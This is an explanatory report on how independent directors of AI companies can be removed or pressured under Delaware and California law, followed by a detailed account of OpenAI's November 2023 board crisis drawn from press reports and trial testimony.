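# Protecting independent AI lab directors from reputational attack and pressure campaigns

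## How directors are chosen, removed and pressed to resign

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no tie to it that would compromise their judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, have governance structures that let people outside management put safety ahead of investors' returns. Using that power can cost other people a great deal of money, and those people can respond without a formal vote, through leaks to the press, staff revolts, threats of lawsuits, private investigations or changes to the company's rules. A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a director resign, lose an election or change a vote by means other than argument inside the boardroom. Some of the criticism in these campaigns is deserved, because directors do make bad decisions and hide conflicts of interest, and a company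 needs some way to remove bad directors.

How well a director can withstand a campaign depends partly on company law, mainly Delaware's, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated there.

### What a board does, and what makes a director independent

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages a company's business or directs the people who manage it. In practice, the board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest deals and leaves daily operations to others. It normally decides by a majority of the directors present at a meeting. One director can seldom block a decision alone, but on a small board the departure of one or two can reverse a decision, which gives campaigners good reason to target individual directors.

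Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes care as being reasonably informed before deciding and loyalty as putting the corporation's interests above one's own. Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to largely the same standards.

Under Delaware law, a director's independence depends on the decision at hand. Section 144 defines a "disinterested director" as one who is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A family, financial, professional or employment relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. At a company listed on a stock exchange, a director who meets the exchange's independence criteria is presumed disinterested, and rebutting that presumption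 requires "substantial and particularized facts". Nomination by an interested investor does not by itself count against a director. These tests concern only a director's ties, so a director can pass all of them and still give in to public pressure.

A company's own rules are set out in its charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, and its bylaws. The charter ranks above the bylaws and is usually harder to change. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, and charters routinely give the board that power as well. A protection for directors is therefore usually harder to remove if it is in the charter.

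### Why some AI companies want directors who can overrule investors

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board and can replace it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, attribute the decision to depart from this model to three beliefs: that the firm should serve society as well as its usual stakeholders, that investor-appointed directors cannot be trusted to do so, and that independent guardians with power over investors can represent society instead.

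OpenAI's current structure puts those beliefs into practice through an outside appointment right, the power of a body other than ordinary shareholders to choose directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the operating business. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But on safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, under the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General.

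The obvious objection is that such guardians answer to nobody but themselves. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Earlier critics mostly worried that guardians would do too little, because the company's need for fresh capital, commercial partners, a valued founder and staff paid in shares would lead them to give in to pressure for profit. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians may do too much and hurt both investors and their own mission. They see a partial remedy in a shareholder override, which lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the guardians' power, but they concede that it also weakens the guardians. Their evidence comes from three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's), and Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter write that they do not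 know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good or bad for society.

### Five ways to lose a seat

In *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery read section 141(b) of the state's corporation statute as recognising three ways, other than death, for a sitting director's term to end: the election of a qualified successor, resignation, and removal. Real disputes are easier to follow using five routes instead of three.

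**Lost election.** Many companies use plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed director needs only one vote (see *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Even where a company requires a majority, a director who falls short stays in office until a successor takes over, unless he or she resigns. Some companies therefore collect a resignation in advance, which takes effect if the director misses the required vote. Section 141(b) allows them to make it irrevocable.

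A challenger can run a proxy contest, asking other shareholders to vote for its candidates instead of the company's. Since 2022, contested elections in the United States have used a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates and so lets voters reject an individual director. A cheaper method is the "vote no" campaign, which opposes a director without offering a rival. The *2025 Proxy Season Review* (2025) from ISS, a firm that advises investors on voting, counted 23 companies facing such campaigns, up from 16 in 2024. Even so, the number of directors who failed to win majority support fell for the third year in a row.

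**Removal by vote** ends a director's term early. Whoever has the right to remove the director votes, and the removal threshold is the share of votes required.

**Non-renewal** happens when a director's term ends and the people who nominate or appoint directors choose somebody else. They don't have to accuse the director of wrongdoing or explain their decision. On a self-perpetuating board, where members choose their own successors, the director's colleagues make this decision.

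Opponents may try to remove a director by changing the rules so that the director is no longer eligible. An investor named Crown tried something similar in *Kurz v. Holbrook*. Crown could appoint two directors of a company named EMAK but could not vote on the others. It gathered enough support to amend the bylaws and cut the board to three seats while five directors were sitting, which would have given it a majority. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held the amendment void. He reasoned that a bylaw also cannot disqualify a director in mid-term, because qualifications apply before the term begins. Otherwise a board that can amend the bylaws could remove its own members, which Delaware had prohibited for 89 years. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Kurz v. Holbrook in Part* (2010) reports that the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling on board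 size.

A new rule can still keep a director from standing for re-election. The charter may also allow more than the bylaws do, since Laster acknowledged an earlier case in which the court had upheld a limited disqualification clause in a charter. California has a similar rule for nonprofits. The 2009 text of the California Code lets a board declare a seat vacant when its holder fails a qualification, but only if that qualification was already in force when the term began.

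A Delaware director may resign at any time by written or electronic notice, and the resignation takes effect on delivery unless it specifies a later date or event. No vote, waiting period or cause is required. Even a charter that required the support of 90 percent of shareholders to remove a director would not stop a frightened director from resigning by email.

Removal rules affect resignations only indirectly. A director who knows that opponents lack the votes can stay on, whereas one who expects to lose next month may prefer to leave quietly now. The rules don't protect directors from career damage, the loss of colleagues' goodwill or legal costs. For legal costs, Section 145 requires a company to reimburse a director who successfully defends a lawsuit over board service, and permits it to buy insurance and to pay legal bills as they come in. Paying bills as they come in is optional unless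 the company has promised to do so. The company generally cannot withdraw a promise in its charter or bylaws after the conduct that led to the suit.

### Delaware's rules on removal

By default, section 141(k) lets holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause (roughly, serious misconduct or unfitness). The majority is of all such shares, not just those voted, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. At EMAK, the challengers needed 3,517,162 of 7,034,322 shares to remove two directors, and by Laster's conservative count they exceeded that number by 14,443.

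The main exception covers staggered boards, which are divided into classes, usually three, with one class standing for election each year. Shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A second exception applies to cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill and a shareholder may cast them all for one candidate. In that case, the statute bars removing a single director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that person. A group with more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the shares can be sure of electing one director when *n* seats are open, so on a board of nine, slightly more than a tenth of the shares can block such a removal.

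Under Section 141(k), when the charter entitles the holders of a class of stock to elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. If a trust holds the class, ordinary investors cannot vote to remove the director without cause.

A company cannot give its directors more protection from removal than the statute allows. VAALCO, which had no staggered board, allowed directors to be removed only for cause, and Vice Chancellor Laster struck down those rules in December 2015. Majority removal "is the rule", according to the ruling as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), and the only exceptions are those in the statute.

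Shareholders can abolish a staggered board, so the protection it gives directors depends on how difficult the company's rules make that. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), a director objected to a plan under which shareholders would first abolish the staggered board and then remove him without cause, but the court allowed it. Under the older common law, a director had a vested right to serve out the term unless there was cause for removal. Delaware no longer recognises such a right against a properly expressed majority vote of shareholders.

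### Nine seats, five needed

If all nine directors on a board stand for election every year, a challenger can win a majority of five seats at one annual meeting. A challenger who already controls most of the shares may not have to wait for that meeting, because shareholders can remove these directors without cause whenever they can validly act.

If the nine directors are instead divided into three classes of three, the challenger can win at most three seats at the first annual meeting, and the incumbents still outvote its directors six to three. At the second meeting it can win three more, which gives it a majority of six. It therefore has to persuade the shareholders twice, about a year apart. If it appears just after an annual meeting, the process takes nearly two years.

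*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) tested how well this delay protects against takeovers. In its data on hostile bids from 1996 to 2000, no bidder won control through a shareholder vote against an "effective" staggered board. Some staggered boards are not effective because a challenger can get around them. For example, if the charter leaves the number of seats to the bylaws and shareholders can fill new ones, a challenger could enlarge the board from nine to nineteen, elect ten allies and take control at once.

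Staggered elections protect an individual director less than they protect the board as a whole, because a pressure campaign may target only one director, who can be voted out in a single election. How long a director is safe from the voters depends on when their class is next up for election, which could be almost three years away or next month.

Investors have long disliked staggered boards because they protect poor directors as well as good ones. Diligent, a governance software and data company, reports that 11 percent of S&P 500 companies have them, down from 60 percent in 2000. They are much more common among newly listed companies. *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (Governance Intelligence, 2025) describes a study of 225 companies after their stock market listings, in which 88 percent had adopted a staggered board when they listed.

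### When the directors are the only voters

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware applies much the same rules to it by putting "members" where the statute refers to stockholders, which raises the question of who the members are. In the bylaws that OpenAI filed with California in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the answer was the directors themselves. Joining the board made a person a member, and the members had the exclusive right to elect directors, to remove them with or without cause, and to amend the bylaws. (The charter in the same filing provided that the corporation would have no members. On either reading, nobody outside the boardroom had a vote.)

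Under these bylaws, investors could not vote out an OpenAI director, but fellow directors could. Delaware bars directors from removing other directors, but this gave little protection because the same people could act as members. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes the board as answerable only to itself throughout, with a majority able to add or remove members. On a board of six, a majority is four people. OpenAI may have amended the bylaws before November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and most of the directors then left.

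California's nonprofit statute partly protects directors from removal by their colleagues. Under *Corporations Code section 5222*, a majority of directors in office may remove a director without cause if the organisation has no members. But if an outside party has the right to designate a director, the board also needs that party's written consent to remove that director.

### Telling an attack from accountability

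These rules apply whether or not a campaign is fair. In *Kurz*, Laster declined to assess anyone's fitness for the board because that judgment belongs to the stockholders. Anyone trying to judge a director's fitness can start with four questions.

Proxy contests are subject to SEC rule 14a-9, *False or misleading statements*, which gives examples of material that may be misleading. One is material that impugns a person's character or reputation "without factual foundation". The rule covers efforts to win shareholders' votes, so it may not apply at all to a leak meant to make a director quit. Enforcement may also be weak. The law firm Sidley complains in *Lying in Corporate Elections* (2024) that activist investors repeatedly break the proxy rules and apparently face no consequences.

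A charge that a director missed meetings or concealed a stake in a supplier plainly bears on the job. A charge about an unpopular opinion from ten years ago usually does not, though it might if the director's role is to represent the public.

Who is spreading the accusation, and what do they stand to gain? An accusation made out of self-interest may still be true. An investor who has lost money, for example, may have examined the accounts more closely than anyone else. A hidden sponsor is more worrying, because the audience cannot allow for a motive it does not know about.

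To answer an accusation, a director needs a specific charge, access to the evidence and freedom to speak. A director who owes the company confidentiality may be unable to rebut a selective leak about a board meeting, because that would require disclosing the rest of the meeting.

People will apply these questions honestly and still disagree. Sometimes they disagree about what counts as a factual foundation. UMB Financial, whose former and current chairmen came from one family, objected to the SEC about a shareholder proposal that questioned whether the family "dominated" the company. Davis Polk's *SEC Staff Declines to Exclude Proposals* reports that the agency's staff did not accept that the statements impugned the directors without foundation. In other cases, people accept the facts but disagree about their relevance. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article identifies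 ten director elections in 2025 in which a majority voted against the director because of concern about the board's gender balance. Shareholders will disagree about whether such a vote holds a director to account for poor recruitment or is political.

At an AI company, people can disagree about what a director's job is. For example, a director might block a profitable product on safety grounds, and an investor might then publish an accurate account of what the decision cost. The criticism is true, the investor makes it openly, and the director is free to reply. Someone who thinks directors work for shareholders will consider it serious, while someone who thinks this director was appointed to make exactly such decisions will take it as evidence that the director did the job properly.

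## How OpenAI's independent directors were pressed to leave in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board. Only the board had the power to remove them, and it had not voted to do so.

Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), the three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the independent directors against Altman.

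Many accounts of that week come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Several participants later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Lawyers took depositions in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Most of these witnesses had money or a reputation at stake, so their testimony may not be neutral even though it was sworn.

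### A paper, and an attempt to remove its author

D'Angelo's seat had come into question before Toner's that year. In deposition extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner described an email that Altman sent the board in April 2023. Altman wrote that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. Quora sold Poe, a product that ran on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But Toner said the board had already agreed that such a conflict would be unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora trained none.

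Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside the company by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and the matter went no further. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to oversee them more actively. But a director whose business buys from the company and its rivals does have a conflict of interest, and most boards would want to discuss it.

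In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices and described Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, more favourably. Altman objected. One person told Bloomberg that Altman was worried that the US Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI at the time, might take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions.

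Sutskever, like Altman, disliked Toner's paper. In sworn testimony from October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called publishing it a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave. Toner sat on the board of a charity with a safety mission, so it is reasonable to think that frank writing about safety was compatible with her job, even though a director of an ordinary company who praised a competitor in print could expect the same reaction.

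The way Altman pursued the complaint did more damage than the complaint itself. Several people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that the others agreed Toner should resign. One of them said he told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. But Bloomberg's sources also said that, while negotiating his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views. The offer makes a flat denial harder to believe, though it is not an admission, since people sometimes apologise just to settle a dispute.

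McCauley agreed under oath that this misrepresentation was one of the incidents behind the dismissal. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, and that they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him at the time (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### What Toner's seat was worth

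If OpenAI's 2017 bylaws still applied in October 2023, removing Toner required votes from four of the six directors. Altman and Brockman presumably supplied two, and Sutskever's support, while it lasted, would have made three. The fourth had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo. A report that McCauley already agreed would therefore have suggested that there were enough votes to remove Toner, and it might have persuaded her to resign before a vote. This is an inference from the numbers, but it explains why the disputed remark about McCauley mattered so much to the other directors.

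| Board | Members | Votes needed | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3 independents, 3 employees | 4 of 6 | Neither group alone |
| If Toner had left and nobody replaced her | 2 independents, 3 employees | 3 of 5 | The employees |
| After 17 November | 3 independents, Sutskever | 3 of 4 | The independents |

The three employees did not vote as a bloc, since Sutskever had turned against Altman. Even without Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could have dismissed Altman by three votes to two. But they would have needed all three votes, so Altman would have kept his job if Sutskever had changed his mind before the dismissal instead of three days after it.

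Toner's departure could also have decided who joined the board next, because the directors chose new members themselves. Toner testified that the board had considered several AI safety researchers, that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background, and that he contributed significantly to the resulting deadlock. If she had left, the employee directors would have held three of the five votes and could have ended the deadlock without the support of any independent director.

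### Friday to Sunday

The board announced Altman's dismissal on the afternoon of 17 November. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned from the company a few hours later and wrote on X that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", as Fortune (2023) reported.

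Employees may have heard a stronger version by phone. McCauley testified that she and other directors received reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her evidence about the calls is secondhand. If they took place, they gave employees a simple story when the directors had told them almost nothing.

On Saturday the company's management weakened the board's position. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal did not stem from "malfeasance" or from financial, business, safety or security matters. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, according to Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. The memo ruled out the explanations most likely to win employees over, and it came from the managers the board was relying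 on to run the company.

Oreskovic describes a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that a group of investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The lawsuits were probably the weaker threat. According to the Harvard Law Review note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), usually only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". But Microsoft had invested $13 billion and ran the servers OpenAI depended on, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing them would effectively paralyse the company's work.

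How far Microsoft used this power is disputed. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nothing in Nadella's reported testimony amounts to a threat to switch off the servers, but a board that depended so heavily on one supplier could see the danger without an explicit threat.

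Leaks kept the negotiations in public view. On Saturday The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but had then wavered and missed a five o'clock deadline to avert mass resignations. Oreskovic could not establish whether anyone resigned when the deadline passed. Employees and investors who read such a report learn that the board is close to giving way, which encourages them to keep pushing. It is impossible to say how much the report affected any one director.

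Altman and Brockman had begun pitching a new AI company to investors, and on Friday night they discussed which colleagues to bring with them. By Sunday they were back at OpenAI's headquarters, where senior executives were pressing the board to reinstate both men and then resign. Those executives included Murati, whom the board had appointed chief executive two days earlier. The company soon appointed another chief executive to replace her.

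### The letter and the job offer

Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI research division and assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them. About 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' letter threatening to resign much more credible. People who resign normally have to find other work and give up any shares they have not yet sold. Microsoft had offered to employ everyone together, under the chief executive they wanted, and was discussing payment for their shares. In texts to Altman and Nadella, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Both figures are about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and nobody knows whether Microsoft would have paid. Nadella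 testified that hiring Altman and other staff was a contingency plan.

The independent directors' worst setback was Sutskever's change of side. He was the only one of the four remaining directors who worked at the company, and he had compiled much of the evidence against Altman. He said in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". The independents still had three of the four votes, but they no longer had anyone inside the company to argue their case.

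### A lawyer's warning and a hostile label

Toner said that during the backlash, a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). Toner is the only source Robison gives for the conversation, and she did not name the lawyer.

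The warning was legally questionable. The directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purpose, so harming the business does not by itself breach those duties. Resigning also would not have undone a decision that Toner had already made. A lawyer could have made a better argument that the board breached its duty of care by acting so quickly. But a director without her own lawyer has little chance of testing any such claim in a few hours. Toner did not resign immediately, and she left only as part of the eventual settlement.

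Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Toner responded that even the company's destruction might be consistent with that mission. Sutskever, describing the exchange under oath, said she replied that it would be consistent, and recalled her wording as even more direct than that.

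Her logic is sound, since a charity can outlive its usefulness or do harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he was sure this was not one of them. The remark still did her great damage, because the people listening had spent years building the company. It is also an unusually clear example of the overreach that worries Fried and Reiter.

Other critics attacked the directors' beliefs. Toner had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about advanced AI. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, speculated about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" in a post quoted by Roberts (2023), using slang for someone who wants to slow technology down. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The board had not explained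 its motives, which made it easier for critics to attribute its decision to effective altruism. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company effectively, not because they wanted to slow its work.

A more serious version of the criticism concerns Anthropic. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and its links to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, works at Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's link to the funder. He also testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a possible merger with OpenAI after the dismissal, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. A director who had praised a rival and was then present when a merger with it was discussed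 should expect questions about a conflict of interest. These facts don't show that Toner voted to help Anthropic, and Sutskever, who disliked her paper, voted the same way.

### The settlement

Altman wanted the board to issue a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg, the directors refused and insisted on keeping D'Angelo, partly so that somebody would remember what had happened. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board, and its other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were not on it, and at first neither were Altman and Brockman.

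McCauley was uneasy about the choice of Taylor as chair. She testified that Altman had proposed him for the board earlier. As she recalled, Taylor had told D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. If she remembered correctly, Taylor had been open about these ties. He might still have met Delaware's tests of independence.

The directors' legal position was strong throughout. With three of four votes, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have outvoted Sutskever, refused to resign and kept looking for a chief executive. But their votes controlled a legal entity whose importance depended on staff who could leave and computing power that belonged to another company. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have kept their seats but lost most of their influence over how anyone built AI.

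No one knows how many employees would have left, and the directors had to decide while executives told them that the company would collapse. Their secure seats gave them some bargaining power. They refused the statement Altman wanted and kept one of their own on the board. A board that investors could have voted out that weekend would have had less bargaining power.

In a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Hetzner, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

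### What the employees stood to lose

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued the company at about $86 billion. By the next day the sale was in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on track once Altman returned, and that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more.

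If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Lightcap estimated that all their equity, excluding Sutskever's, was worth $25 billion, which averages more than $30 million a person, though individual holdings varied widely. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and author of a book about Altman, told the podcast network TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" from the sale and thought their equity would be worthless if Altman left.

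*Amoral Drift* bases its explanation of the week on these holdings. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and run it more profitably and less scrupulously, and each shareholder sells because one person's refusal would make no difference. The usual defences therefore take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI had removed nearly all of that power.

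According to the note, OpenAI's safeguards targeted the wrong people. OpenAI had paid employees and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits, which gave them a shareholder's interest in making money. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they could also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or their servers. The note calls such groups "superstakeholders". Employees who live on wages have a reason to prefer caution, since they can lose their jobs if a gamble fails. But shares in a fast-growing company give employees a reason to take the gamble, and in 2023 skilled AI developers had little reason to fear unemployment.

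The theory fits the timing well, but the note offers only speculation about what happened. Employees had other reasons to sign the letter. Many were loyal to Altman, nobody had given them a proper explanation, and Microsoft had offered them work. Staff without shares might write the same letter if a board dismissed a popular chief executive without explanation. Sutskever's actions don't fit the theory neatly. He had about $4 billion in vested shares and still voted for the dismissal, and he testified that on the Saturday after it he was not worried about losing his equity. He changed sides soon afterwards, and by the time of the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion.

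The note describes two ways to reduce the conflict. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. Somebody would then have to measure safety, large sums would depend on the result, and some dangers would appear only years after employees had received their shares. Alternatively, a company could borrow from investors who care about its mission and use the money to pay staff in cash. One proposed type of bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals, but it would be hard to find enough people willing to lend on those terms.

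### The case against the board

The directors caused some of their own trouble by giving investors and staff no warning. One person told Bloomberg that those who wanted Altman out had not expected so many employees to rally to him so quickly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Nadella said at the trial that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the decision and dismissed the episode as "amateur city", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

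The directors stayed silent because defending themselves more fully would have exposed the people who had confided in them. Some senior executives had complained to the board about Altman, and Bloomberg's source said that employees approached directors warily because they feared repercussions if he found out. Toner later said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots, and had since tried to minimise what they told the board, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence. In Hagey's account, the directors felt unable to reveal this and were counting on her to calm the staff, while she was leading her colleagues against them.

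The independent directors' evidence also had weaknesses. At their request, Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo also claimed that an earlier employer, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman about an allegation that another company had essentially fired Brockman. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned of any facts that changed his view.

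Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. That fear may have been reasonable, given what had happened over Toner, but the secrecy meant that four people voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive before he could see or answer the charges.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the former board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. Taylor, the board's chair, later stressed the firm's finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors,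 customers or business partners.

OpenAI used this finding to rebut Toner, but it contradicts her less than it seems. She had said in December 2023 that the issue was trust. Her complaint about safety was that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. A board can distrust a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

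### Under oath

At the trial, jurors watched a video of Toner attributing the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior", as Fortune (2026) reported. She said that an approach from Sutskever had been a starting point, according to Global News. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to directors. A sceptical juror might have discounted Zilis's evidence because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account of the release agreed with Toner's.

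McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. In her deposition, a lawyer had read out six incidents, and she agreed that each had played a part. They were the remark about Toner, the launch of ChatGPT, Altman's delays in appointing a safety expert to the board, a test of GPT-4 in India without the required safety review, and two misstatements about whether versions of GPT-4 had passed or needed review. In one of the misstatements, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book.

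The evidence for some of the six incidents is stronger than for others. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner. The claim that Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, reached the board through screenshots, and Sutskever admitted that he knew of the matter only secondhand.

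Murati's testimony helped both sides, because she evidently agreed with much of the board's criticism of Altman but opposed its decision to remove him. She said that Altman told different people opposite things, undermined her, and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That report also says she accused him of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says she made this accusation about Musk. She had nevertheless wanted Altman to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

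Sutskever told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He later regretted his part in it and voted to reinstate Altman.

Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings". He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion", but described his removal as "an incredible betrayal". Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony and did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

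On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the time limit decided the case, the court made no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors.

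## What OpenAI changed after 2023, and a resignation over published emails

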